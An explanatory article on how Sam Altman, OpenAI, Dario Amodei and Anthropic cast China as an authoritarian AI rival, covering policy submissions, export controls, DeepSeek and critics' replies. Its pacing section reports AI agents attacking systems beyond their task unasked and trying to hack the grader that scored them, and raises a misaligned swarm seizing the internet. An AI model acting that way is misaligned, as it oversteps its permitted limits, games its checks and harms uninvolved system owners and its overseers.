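# How Sam Altman and Dario Amodei describe China as an authoritarian AI rival

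## How did OpenAI come to describe AI as a contest between democracy and authoritarian rule?

Since 2024, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who head the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic, have argued that democracies must stay ahead of China in artificial intelligence because an authoritarian party rules China. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and makes ChatGPT. Former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Both companies are frontier labs, meaning they build the most capable general AI models of their time.

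In its arguments, OpenAI mentions DeepSeek more than any other Chinese company. DeepSeek is based in Hangzhou and owned by the hedge fund High-Flyer. In January 2025 it released R1, a cheap model that beat OpenAI's o1 on several tests. R1 is open-weight, so anyone may download, run and alter its trained parameters.

In 2017 the government of the People's Republic of China (PRC), which the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) controls, published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, American defense and technology circles took notice immediately. Washington's main countermeasure is export controls, which since October 2022 have limited sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Training a frontier model takes huge numbers of these chips, so the controls should slow Chinese labs down. But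 the 2022 rules still allowed sales of weaker Nvidia chips, and Fortune (2025) reported that DeepSeek stocked up on them before Washington banned those too.

### Altman's op-ed of July 2024

On July 25, 2024, The Washington Post ran an op-ed by Altman titled "Who will control the future of AI?" Altman described two possible worlds. In one, the United States and its allies build AI and spread its benefits widely. In the other, governments that reject those countries' values use AI to entrench themselves. "There is no third option," he wrote. Ma (2024) quoted the passage at length in *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’ will defeat ‘authoritarian AI’*.

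At that point, China was one example among several. Altman mentioned it twice, once for its 2030 goal and once as a country the US would have to keep talking to, and he also gave one sentence to Vladimir Putin. He made his case against authoritarian regimes by predicting that they would hoard AI's medical and educational benefits, spy on their own citizens in new ways, build cyberweapons, and force American companies to share user data. He did not explain how a lead in AI would let Beijing force American companies to do this.

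Altman asked for four things, which Axios outlined in a preview of the piece, along with an interview. First, he wanted AI companies, with government help, to protect their data centers so that hackers could not steal training data or model weights (the trained parameters). This would protect both the country's lead and the companies' most valuable property. Second, he wanted policymakers and private firms to build far more data centers and power plants. He told Axios that state governments also had to do more on power, water and manufacturing. The construction would give American AI firms more computing power, and Altman promised it would also bring jobs across the country.

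Altman's third step was commercial diplomacy. He wanted the federal government to make clear how it would apply export controls and foreign investment rules, and which chips, data and code could be kept in data centers abroad. Countries that joined the American coalition would gain access to the technology, and American companies would gain customers and predictable rules. The fourth step, global norms, is the only one that chiefly serves people outside the industry. Altman suggested a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, or one like ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates internet addresses. He also suggested a fund to help countries that accept "democratic AI protocols" expand their computing capacity.

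Altman's fourth step is hard to reconcile with his claim that no third option exists. China and Russia both belong to the International Atomic Energy Agency, so a similar body for AI would be an arrangement among rivals, which fits neither of the two worlds he first described.

### The March 2025 submission

OpenAI next made the argument at length on March 13, 2025, after Donald Trump had returned to the White House and DeepSeek had released R1. The new administration had asked for ideas for an "AI Action Plan", and Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, answered with a fifteen-page submission containing five proposals. Altman had referred to "authoritarian governments", but Lehane (2025) focused on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), which he called "determined to overtake us by 2030", and wrote of "CCP-built autocratic, authoritarian AI". He thought the party had several advantages: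 it could command energy, data and talent, it could press its AI on poorer countries through the Belt and Road infrastructure program, and it benefited whenever American state laws or European copyright rules restricted its competitors.

The first was that Washington should override state AI laws. Lehane counted 781 AI bills in the states that year. He wanted a voluntary partnership in which companies would share information with the federal government and in return get liability protection and exemption from state rules on frontier models. One example of such rules was California's SB 1047, a bill that would have required safety testing before release. The link to China is that states can enforce their laws more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones. That is true of any domestic regulation, and Lehane did not try to show which of the 781 bills would cost enough to matter.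 Meyer (2025), in *OpenAI points to China as reason why it should escape copyright rules*, pointed out that Altman had asked for AI regulation many times.

OpenAI wanted to loosen export controls for many countries and possibly tighten them for China. In its last days, the Biden administration had issued an AI Diffusion Framework, which Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) called the most comprehensive US attempt so far to regulate access to computing power worldwide. Only 18 close allies could import advanced chips without a cap. Lehane proposed to keep the framework's three tiers, admit many more countries to the top one, and drop the caps there. China and its few allies would stay at the bottom, with no access to "democratic AI systems" and possibly stricter chip rules than before. He used a sales term, "Total Addressable Market", for the world minus the PRC and its allies. He reserved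 the middle tier for countries that have let controlled chips leak to China, so an autocracy that prevented such leaks would not belong in it.

The copyright proposal has the most dramatic language. Courts had not settled whether American companies could train models on copyrighted work without permission. Lehane asked the government to protect the practice as fair use, at the expense of writers and publishers, who would go unpaid. He warned that if Chinese developers have free access to data and Americans don't, "the race for AI is effectively over". It is plausible that restrictions would put American companies at a disadvantage, since a ruling for American authors would bind OpenAI and do little to stop a lab in Hangzhou. But Lehane gave no estimate of how much worse a model gets without the disputed material, so he didn't show that the disadvantage would decide the race.

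On infrastructure, Lehane wrote that hundreds of billions of dollars are available for investment worldwide and will go to CCP-backed projects if America is slow. He asked for tax credits, loans, government commitments to buy computing power, a transmission-building act on the scale of the 1956 highway program, and special zones with faster environmental permits.

The fifth proposal, government adoption of AI, relies least on China as a justification. Lehane said that the PRC has ambitious targets for AI in its administration, security services and military, and that Washington should set a better example. The detailed pages cover procurement and don't mention China. OpenAI said that the federal security review for cloud software takes 12 to 18 months, compared with one to three in the private sector, and that the government should pay for custom national-security models that have no commercial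 market.

### What OpenAI said about DeepSeek

Lehane rated R1 "at best on par with several US models" but took it as a sign that the American lead was narrowing. He saw the danger as political, and compared DeepSeek with Huawei, the Chinese telecoms manufacturer that Washington has long treated as a security threat. Lehane wrote that building on DeepSeek's models in critical infrastructure was risky because the company "could be compelled by the CCP to manipulate its models to cause harm". He called DeepSeek "state-subsidized, state-controlled, and freely available". Its users gave up their privacy, he argued, because Chinese law obliges the company to hand over their data and the company uses the data to train better systems for the party. He added that the models were more likely to give instructions for identity fraud and intellectual property theft, which he took to reflect the CCP's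 attitude to American property rights.

The evidence for these claims is thin. Lehane linked only one outside source for the passage, a post on Cisco's security blog. He gave no evidence of the subsidy or the state control, and he did not say which Chinese law he meant. TechRadar's *OpenAI calls on US government to ban DeepSeek* noted that there was no direct evidence of government control, although DeepSeek's chatbot refuses to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre.

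The Internet Governance Project (2025), a group of internet-policy scholars, objected that OpenAI had conflated DeepSeek's app, which depends on a platform in China, with its model, which is a downloadable file. A hospital in Ohio that runs R1 on its own machines need not send anything to Hangzhou. This seems right, and it removes the privacy argument against downloaded models. The manipulation argument still applies, because whatever a developer has trained into the weights remains in the downloaded copy. The project also stated flatly that DeepSeek is not state-subsidized, with no more proof than Lehane had given for the opposite.

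A later government test partly supports OpenAI. Evaluators at NIST, the US standards agency, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. They reported security shortcomings and censored answers that may put developers and consumers at risk. These are real defects, but they don't show that the party ordered anyone to sabotage a model.

Lehane's list of conditions that "could" apply to data centers in top-tier countries included a ban on PRC-produced equipment, such as Huawei's Ascend chips, "and models that violate user privacy and create security risks". This is narrower than press reports that OpenAI wanted DeepSeek banned. OpenAI's spokesperson Liz Bourgeois then said that the company was not asking for outright restrictions on using models like DeepSeek's. It wanted more countries to get American computing power on condition that their data centers avoid risky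 PRC technology, according to TipRanks' *OpenAI Urges U.S. to Rethink AI Export Policies Amid Concerns Over Chinese Lab*. Her account fits the text better than the press reports did, but the practical difference may be small, because nobody could run DeepSeek in a data center that must exclude Chinese models to get American chips.

### From ideology to electricity, and then to copying

Over the rest of 2025, OpenAI described China more as an industrial competitor. In May the company launched "OpenAI for Countries", an offer to build data centers abroad and run local versions of ChatGPT in them. Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* (2025) observed that OpenAI needed such expansion for its enormous investments to pay off, and was also presenting the plan as a way to counter Chinese influence. In a June paper, OpenAI (2025) said the aim was for AI around the world to rest "on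 American rather than PRC technology".

By autumn OpenAI had turned to electricity. Its *Electrons Are Destiny* (2025) opened with a page of figures on Chinese power plants, and Lehane used them to make his case in a letter to the White House on October 27. China added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, and the United States added 51. Lehane called the difference an "electron gap" and asked for a national target of 100 gigawatts a year, with looser permitting, wider tax credits and a strategic reserve of copper, rare earths and other materials. This argument is better than most of those in March, because anyone can check its numbers and no one doubts that data centers need power. It also doesn't depend on whether China is democratic or authoritarian.

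In August 2025, Altman told reporters "I'm worried about China" and doubted that chip controls alone would hold it back, Asianet Newsable reported. In February 2026, he called the progress of Chinese technology companies "remarkable" and said it was close to the frontier in some areas, according to eWeek's *Sam Altman Calls China’s AI Rise ‘Remarkable’ as Global Tech Race Heats Up* (2026).

Days before that second interview, on February 12, 2026, OpenAI had sent the House committee on China a memo with a different complaint, about distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs to gain some of its abilities cheaply. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American labs, Seetharaman and Arámburo (2026) reported in *OpenAI says China's DeepSeek trained its AI by distilling US models*. The company said it had seen accounts linked to DeepSeek employees reach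 its models through third-party routers that hid the source of the requests, and that those employees had written code to collect outputs automatically. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to The News.

These are specific claims about conduct OpenAI could observe, unlike the "state-controlled" label of 2025. Outsiders can't inspect the account records, but ASIS International reported that Anthropic has told Congress of similar activity from China. OpenAI kept its earlier framing in the memo's title, "Updated Stakes for American-Led, Democratic AI", but changed how it described the rival. In March 2025 Lehane feared a party that could direct resources at will, and by 2026 OpenAI was also describing a company that gets ahead by copying. The two descriptions are compatible, but critics had already pointed out that OpenAI defends its own training on other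 people's work as learning but objects when DeepSeek learns from ChatGPT.

OpenAI's language has also varied with what it was asking for. On May 26, 2026, Lehane (2026) asked congressional leaders for a dedicated government supply of computing power and wrote only of "adversaries", without naming China. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) described two groups of ChatGPT accounts, likely from China, that the company had banned. Then in July, Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, came close to the performance of the best American models, and some in Washington talked of restrictions. OpenAI signed an industry letter against restricting open-weight models, alongside Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Google, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Sixteen months earlier, it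 had suggested keeping some Chinese models out of allied data centers. The two positions do not flatly contradict each other, since Lehane had also written in 2025 that the world needs both open and closed models, but OpenAI's emphasis had changed considerably.

### Is the race a sales pitch?

Companies were warning about Chinese competition to influence policy in Washington well before Altman's op-ed. Transformer traces the practice to 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg, testifying to the Senate about a Facebook privacy scandal, warned that restrictions on American technology would let Chinese competitors pull ahead. Defense contractors used the same warning to argue for a larger military AI budget. In 2024 opponents of SB 1047, with money from the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, told Californians that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think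 tank New America, called it an open secret in Washington that people can get a proposal through if they "attach the word China to anything".

The New Yorker reported in April 2026 that Altman had told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. When the officials asked for his source, he answered, "I've heard things." Officials looked into the claim and found no evidence of such a project, and one concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch", as Kanchwala (2026) recounts in *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government*. China did publish a plan that year for industrial leadership by 2030, which gave the claim some basis, but the plan fell far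 short of a crash program. The conclusion about a sales pitch comes from a single unnamed official, who was judging Altman's motives from outside.

Andrew Marantz of The New Yorker said on WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI* that Altman had compared AI to the Manhattan Project since before OpenAI existed, with China as the enemy for national-security purposes and Google for commercial ones. The New Yorker also described a 2017 "countries plan" to have world powers, including China and Russia, bid against each other for OpenAI's technology. PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan to pit world leaders against each other* reports that OpenAI called that account "ridiculous" and said people had only "batted around" ideas for encouraging cooperation. If the plan was as serious as former employees say, it is hard to reconcile with a firm belief that authoritarian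 states must never get the technology first.

As further evidence, Transformer notes that the March 2025 submission mentions China more than 30 times. This is accurate, since "China", "Chinese", "PRC" and "CCP" appear about 36 times in total. Altman's op-ed has only two mentions, but it is much shorter, and I would not give the count much weight.

The administration had just made "global dominance" in AI national policy, so anyone writing to it for help had reason to talk about rivals. Lehane mentioned them often, which shows emphasis but not whether he believed what he wrote.

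In *Sam Altman Indicted by ChatGPT*, Wright (2025) gave ChatGPT the submissions that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had sent to the White House, and asked it to rank the companies by how much they stressed beating China and by how much government help they wanted. OpenAI ranked first on both. Wright took this as evidence that OpenAI's alarm about China serves its lobbying, though he admitted that he cannot know what Altman really thinks. The evidence is weak because it covers only three companies and relies on a chatbot's rankings, and because a company that sincerely feared China would also ask for a lot of help.

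Lehane explained OpenAI's reasons to Brunswick Group (2025). He said that only two countries can build AI at scale, that about $175 billion in infrastructure money will go to projects backed by one or the other, and that the American lead was somewhere between six months and three years. In Fox Business' *OpenAI lays out key proposals for Trump admin AI Action Plan*, he compared the moment to 1944, when the United States set up a world financial system based on the dollar, and argued that whoever builds the infrastructure first keeps control of it. OpenAI can profit from his warning about a narrowing lead, but the warning looks more credible after Kimi K3 than it did in early 2025.

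OpenAI uses the narrow American lead over China to justify too much. That lead is a good reason to guard model weights and build power plants. It is a much weaker reason to exempt AI companies from state safety rules or from paying authors, unless those burdens are large enough to decide the race, which Lehane did not show. Wright directed his charge of opportunism mainly at Altman. Amodei also plays up the Chinese threat when he lobbies, but Wright thought his hawkishness came more from conviction.

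## Why does Dario Amodei argue that democracies must keep a lead over China?

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei wrote that "powerful AI", his term for AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things, might defeat most diseases and lift billions of people out of poverty. But he saw no strong reason to think it would also spread democracy and peace. AI can help autocrats by improving surveillance and propaganda, so he concluded that democracies would have to fight for the outcome they want.

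### The entente strategy

His plan for doing so was an "entente strategy", a term from a forthcoming paper by RAND, an American policy research organization. A coalition of democracies would gain a clear lead in powerful AI, even a temporary one, by securing its supply chain, scaling up quickly, and blocking or delaying its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. It would then use AI to build military superiority as a threat, and offer to share AI's benefits with any country that supported its strategy of promoting democracy. Amodei compared the offer to Atoms for Peace, the American program of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology. As more countries accepted, the worst adversaries would become isolated, until they too were better off giving up the competition to receive the benefits and avoid having to "fight a superior foe". He hoped this might lead to an "eternal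 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

The last step is the hardest to believe. In the same essay, Amodei wanted democracies to offer AI services that autocracies cannot block or monitor. He imagined everyone carrying an AI version of Srđa Popović, the activist who helped topple Slobodan Milošević in Serbia. China's population might well gain from the bargain, but the CCP would be letting foreigners help its opponents remove it. It would have reason to refuse no matter how generous the offer was, and the strategy would then depend on the threat.

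### Tegmark's objection and Amodei's answer

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, replied the same month in *The Hopium Wars* (Tegmark, 2024), where he took "scaling quickly" to mean racing to build AGI. If the West races, he argued, China almost certainly will too, and both will cut corners on safety. He called this a "suicide race" because both sides lose massively if either builds AGI that nobody can control, whereas the winner of an ordinary arms race ends up better off than the loser. He thought both sides would probably lose, since researchers were closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it.

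Tegmark's alternative was "tool AI", which people can control and use for specific goals. Governments would set safety standards for it, as they do for drugs and aircraft, and companies could not deploy AGI until they had shown quantitatively that it was safe. He expected the United States and China each to adopt such standards out of self-interest. That works only if both governments share Tegmark's view of how dangerous AGI is.

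In a February 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China and technology, Amodei said that a lead could give the United States time to make its AI systems safe. He agreed that racing is dangerous. But if the two countries are level, he said, it is rational for both to keep pushing, and anyone who proposes a safety law in America will hear that China would jump ahead. He called that objection "absolutely correct". If the United States is two years ahead, it can spend perhaps six months on safety and still be in front. A country can widen its lead by speeding up, but that leaves less time for care. Amodei preferred export controls because they widen the lead by slowing the rival down. He also said that the approach "may be futile" and that a gap of more than two years wasn't feasible.

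Whether this answers Tegmark depends on how long it takes to learn to control AGI. If another six months of work is enough, a two-year lead is very valuable. But Tegmark was willing to wait a couple of decades, and Amodei doesn't think a lead that long is possible.

Someone also has to make the leading companies use their lead for safety. Amodei proposed legislation, which can bind every American lab at once but not Chinese ones. A lead makes such laws easier to defend, but it doesn't get them passed. A month after the interview, OpenAI was citing Chinese competition as a reason to override state AI laws. In January 2026, Amodei acknowledged in *The Adolescence of Technology* that American policymakers had largely rejected even the export controls and modest regulation that Anthropic was asking for.

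### The DeepSeek arithmetic

When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, many people concluded that export controls had failed. Amodei replied in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that DeepSeek's costs were about what people should have expected.

Amodei uses a scaling curve in his argument, which relates a model's quality to the money spent training it. In his hypothetical example, a $1 million model solves 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. Better methods and hardware shift the curve, so the same quality costs less each year. Amodei guessed that the cost was falling by a factor of about 4 a year.

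Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to twelve months before Amodei wrote the essay, so on that trend an equally good model should by then have cost three to four times less to train. DeepSeek's V3, the base model for R1, was not as good. Amodei put it about 2x behind on the scaling curve, roughly the difference that halving the training budget would make. Together, a fourfold drop in cost and a twofold gap in quality mean that a training cost about 8x lower than that of the older American models would be "on trend". DeepSeek reported spending about $6 million. Eight times that is about $48 million, consistent with Amodei's statement that Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's".

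The calculation is sound, but its inputs are uncertain. The factor of 2 is Amodei's own rating of a competitor's model, and the factor of 4 is a guess. In 2020 his team estimated yearly progress from better algorithms alone at 1.68x. At that rate V3 should have cost only about 3.4 times less than Sonnet, and DeepSeek would have beaten the trend if Sonnet cost more than about $20 million. Amodei's claim that V3 was nothing unusual therefore depends on the higher figure. He had reasons for using it, since the 2020 estimate left out hardware and progress had probably sped up.

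He then argued that cheaper training makes chips more important. Companies still spend as much as before or more, he said, because building a smarter model is worth so much to them. American and Chinese labs would both adopt DeepSeek's methods, and the labs with more chips would get further.

The research firm SemiAnalysis had reported that DeepSeek owned about 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper-generation chips, worth around $1 billion. Amodei thought this was within a factor of two or three of what the big American labs had, so it was no surprise that DeepSeek could build a strong model. But he expected powerful AI to take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, most likely in 2026 or 2027. He wrote that smugglers can hide $1 billion of trade but would find it hard to hide $10 billion, let alone $100 billion. Export controls could therefore stop China from building powerful AI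 even if they failed to stop a company like DeepSeek.

Amodei therefore saw two possible worlds, depending on whether China gets millions of chips. If it does, the world is bipolar, and America and China both have what he calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He did not think that balance would last, because China could probably direct more talent and money to military uses and, with its industrial base, might take a commanding lead "not just for AI but for everything". If China doesn't get the chips, the world is unipolar, at least for a while. America and its allies might then turn a temporary lead into a lasting one, because AI can help build smarter AI. Amodei considered well-enforced export controls the only thing that could keep millions of chips out of China.

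Amodei did not see DeepSeek's staff as adversaries, and described them as "very talented engineers" who seemed to want to make useful technology. He saw the danger in the authoritarian government to which they were "beholden". This is a more defensible position than the one OpenAI took two months later, when it called DeepSeek "state-controlled" without giving evidence, because Amodei's argument requires only that Beijing could use the company's work if it wanted to. He told ChinaTalk that his view would be completely different if China had liberalized over the previous 10 or 15 years. He also wanted Chinese users to benefit from American AI by renting a model's time for work on cancer drugs or energy, while the American company blocked questions about hydrogen bombs. In practice, distinguishing between the people and the government doesn't help Chinese engineers much, since the export controls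 keep chips from all of them.

### The argument in 2026

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei argued that AI could remove a check on autocrats. They need people to carry out their orders, and there are limits to how inhumane most people are willing to be. Police and soldiers can refuse, but AI systems that run drones, read everyone's messages and pick out the disloyal would not have those limits. Amodei ranked the CCP first among the actors who might abuse AI in this way, because China combines strong AI, an autocratic government and a high-tech surveillance state that it already uses against the Uyghurs. He ranked democracies with advanced AI second, autocracies with large data centers but no leading labs third, and AI companies, including his own, fourth.

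Amodei had also become more worried about AI that builds AI. In a footnote to the 2024 essay, he had expected its effect to be "smaller than you might imagine". Now he warned of a "runaway advantage", in which each generation of AI designs the next and nobody can catch the leader. A balance of power would not reassure him either, because each bloc could still repress its own population. So he wanted no sales of chips, chipmaking tools or data centers to the CCP. Some American officials and companies say such sales help America by spreading its technology. Amodei compared this to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and boasting that Boeing made the casings.

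Four months later, Anthropic specified the lead it wanted in *2028* (2026), a policy paper published on May 14. The paper describes two scenarios. In one, Washington tightens the chip rules and stops distillation, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028. Democracies use that time to set rules for AI. In the other, Washington does not act. Chinese models are a few months behind, but Chinese companies and the army adopt them faster, and cheap Chinese data centers spread through poorer countries. The paper's introduction also raises the possibility that China overtakes America, which the full scenario doesn't include.

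Anthropic called the export controls "incredibly successful", but it still had to explain why China was close. It cited an analysis which found that Huawei would produce only 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. It said that Chinese labs kept up by distilling American models, smuggling in chips and renting others in data centers abroad. Federal prosecutors had charged a co-founder of the server company Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion of servers to China. The alleged total is more than the $1 billion Amodei thought smugglers could hide, though far less than $100 billion. Anthropic also noted that Alibaba and ByteDance train their best models on American chips in Southeast Asia. Amodei had told ChinaTalk in 2025 that offshore access was "of less immediate concern" because the United States could cut it off instantly, but a year later it was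 one of the main loopholes Anthropic wanted closed.

Anthropic wrote that the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line after which one side has won for good. It described a continuing contest on four fronts instead: how intelligent the models are, how widely each country uses them at home, how widely it sells them abroad, and how politically stable it stays. This is sensible, but it doesn't fit well with Anthropic's claim that an advantage in computing power compounds into "a durable lead in AI itself". If leads compound like that, there may be a point after which the other side cannot catch up, which would effectively be a finish line.

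In June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei expanded on the coalition he had described in 2024. Members would share chips and chipmaking equipment freely and deny them to outsiders. They would coordinate safety rules, defend one another with AI, and renounce AI-powered repression. The coalition would begin with democracies and later admit less similar countries that met its standards, and "ideally, the entire world would eventually join". To join, China would have to give up the uses of AI that Amodei fears most. To illustrate the stakes, he wrote that a country three years behind in AI might be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. In 2025, he had thought the largest feasible gap was two years.

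### Ding's critique

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University who studies how new technologies spread, responded to the May paper in his newsletter, ChinAI. In *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, he compared Anthropic's certainty to religious dogma.

Ding complained that the deadline keeps moving, and said he had been hearing since 2017 that AGI was two years away. In January 2025 Amodei expected transformative AI in 2026 or 2027, and by May 2026 Anthropic was writing about 2028. The complaint is a fair warning about the field but a weak criticism of Amodei. Anthropic wrote that it expects such systems "to have arrived" by 2028, which is compatible with 2027, and Amodei had told ChinaTalk that the critical period might run to 2030.

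Ding makes a better argument about how quickly countries can use a powerful model once it exists. Anthropic claimed that a government can field a new military capability in "weeks, not years". Ding replied that general-purpose technologies have never spread that fast. He studied more than ten of them for a book and found that they took a long time to change economies. Electricity took decades to transform armies, mainly through communications, transport and logistics rather than spectacular weapons. He also disputed Amodei's assumption that China would put AI to use faster than America if their models were equal. Chinese businesses adopt cloud computing at half the American rate, even though China has large cloud companies such as Alibaba.

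The timing matters for export controls because, in the long term, they push China to build its own advanced chips. Amodei conceded to ChinaTalk that China would probably catch up in chipmaking within 10 to 15 years, but called that period "almost irrelevant". He is right to ignore this drawback if AI changes the balance of power by 2030. If the change takes a decade or more, as Ding expects, the controls may lose their effect just when they are needed.

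Amodei's best reply is that AI already does part of the work of AI research, whereas no earlier technology, including electricity, improved itself. Ding acknowledged that this could make AI different but discussed it only briefly. He pointed to an OpenAI experiment in which three engineers built a product with AI-written code and, for a time, spent every Friday cleaning up the "slop". He thought a larger organization would need much longer to adapt. A reader objected in the comments that Ding was not taking seriously the prospect of massive improvement on a short timeline.

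Self-improvement answers Ding's objection about how fast models get better, but it has less bearing on how fast armies adopt them, since somebody still has to build the drones, test them and train the soldiers. Amodei partly agreed. He wrote in a footnote to *The Adolescence of Technology* that many consequences of powerful AI may come a few years after the technology. Hacking is the likely exception, because software doesn't have to be manufactured. Anthropic reported that the makers of Firefox used its Mythos Preview model to fix more security bugs in one month than they had in all of 2025. An attacker with such a model could presumably work as quickly. Ding thought the Firefox case also showed how well defended many of Firefox's systems already were.

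Ding also objected to there being only two scenarios. He argued that much more would have to happen for China's keeping pace in AI to lead to repression around the world. He saw this as the reverse of an earlier mistake, when Americans expected the internet to make other countries democratic. Countries also don't choose between an all-American and an all-Chinese system. Perplexity, an American AI company, has offered its customers Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it retrained to remove the censorship. This is a good objection to the claim that whoever leads in AI sets its values, but it doesn't address Amodei's fear of what the CCP could do with powerful AI inside China, where nobody is allowed to retrain the models to suit dissidents.

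Finally, Ding was not convinced that a large American lead makes AI safer. He cited a theoretical study of AI races in which Armstrong and colleagues found that adding competitors raises the danger under some conditions and lowers it under others. Their result concerns the number of competitors more than the size of the lead, so it is only weak evidence against Amodei's argument.

### How large is the lead?

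American labs were still ahead in late 2026, but by less than Anthropic wants. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, calculated that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. In May 2026 CAISI, the AI testing center at NIST, put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reported that Britain's AI Security Institute estimated the gap for open models at four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025.

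Kimi K3 made the lead look smaller still. When Moonshot released it in July, it beat the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI at front-end coding in tests by the evaluator Arena, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). But in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), British and American government testers found it significantly below the newest American models at hacking, which matters far more to Amodei's argument than front-end coding does.

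Some analysts measure the gap in test scores instead. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June, after an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run China Daily, put the gap at about 3%. These figures are hard to compare with the estimates in months, because scores bunch together as models approach the maximum score, even if one country still reaches each level much later than the other.

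So far, neither of Amodei's two worlds from January 2025 has come about. China has far less computing power than the United States, yet its models are months behind rather than years. Anthropic blames the loopholes. If that is right, closing them should widen the gap, and there were signs of this by November. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported that chip controls and a crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind, which is still short of the 12 months that Anthropic set as its minimum. But Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counted dozens of strong Chinese developers against three American leaders, so holding back one or two of them may not be enough.

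## What happened to the China argument when the same leaders proposed slowing down?

On September 12, 2026, Amodei published an essay asking the AI industry, including his own company, to slow down. He still wanted democracies to stay ahead of China, but he now also used their lead to work out how much they could slow down without losing it.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. He feared that this process, called recursive self-improvement, could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task without being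 asked to. The agents also tried to hack the "grader" that scored their work. Nobody was hurt and the damage was minimal, but Amodei worried that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, just as badly aligned with its developers' wishes, could take over the whole internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

He thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. Now he believed "an extra year or two" of safety work, before models reach critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk. He called his proposal pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without halting it, so that safety work can keep up.

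### Three steps and a condition

Amodei's first step was for each frontier lab to admit embedded evaluators, outside experts with access similar to that of employees. They would check that the company keeps its safety commitments and report incidents. He compared them to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. Anthropic committed to this step immediately. In the second step, labs in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. Some of this would need government help, since the law restricts agreements among competitors. In the third step, democratic governments would coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible", while taking seriously how hard it is to verify that the other side complies.

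Amodei argued that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead "authoritarian regimes, chiefly the Chinese Communist Party" (quoted in Shultz, 2026, *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*). If they slow down by more, he argued, projects associated with the CCP will pull ahead. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes his view that this "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world", because China could then dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

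Suppose, for illustration, that American labs would build a dangerously capable model in January 2028 if they didn't slow down, and that Chinese labs would build one six months later, in July. The American labs could then spend up to six extra months making theirs safe. If they took a year, the Chinese model would come first. An extra year of safety work therefore requires a 12-month lead, and two extra years require a 24-month lead. Anthropic had set a lead of 12 to 24 months as its target in May. Amodei asks for slower AI and tighter chip controls in the same essay because the controls are meant to create the time that slowing down would use up.

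The existing lead over China is too short for that. *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Amodei wrote in November that American labs are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead. In 2025 he had talked of using only part of the lead for safety. The September condition allows democracies to use all of it, which is risky when nobody knows exactly how long it is.

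Bauschard objects that Amodei never says what the lead is in. One country can be ahead in the best models and the other in robots, factories or the number of people using AI, and he thinks an advantage matters only if it changes what one side can do to the other. This makes the permissible delay hard to calculate, because it depends on which skill the labs measure. Kimi K3, for example, did much better at front-end coding than at hacking. Hacking seems the better measure, given what Amodei fears.

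The condition also assumes that China's progress doesn't depend on America's. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that slowing American labs would slow Chinese ones too, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to draw on. If Chinese labs rely on distillation as heavily as Anthropic says they do, the argument is strong. A lab can catch up quickly by copying, but once it has caught up it has to do its own research, so a six-month lead might allow for more than six months of delay. How much more depends on how good Chinese labs are without American models to learn from, and Amodei and his critics disagree about that.

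### Do chip controls get in the way of cooperation?

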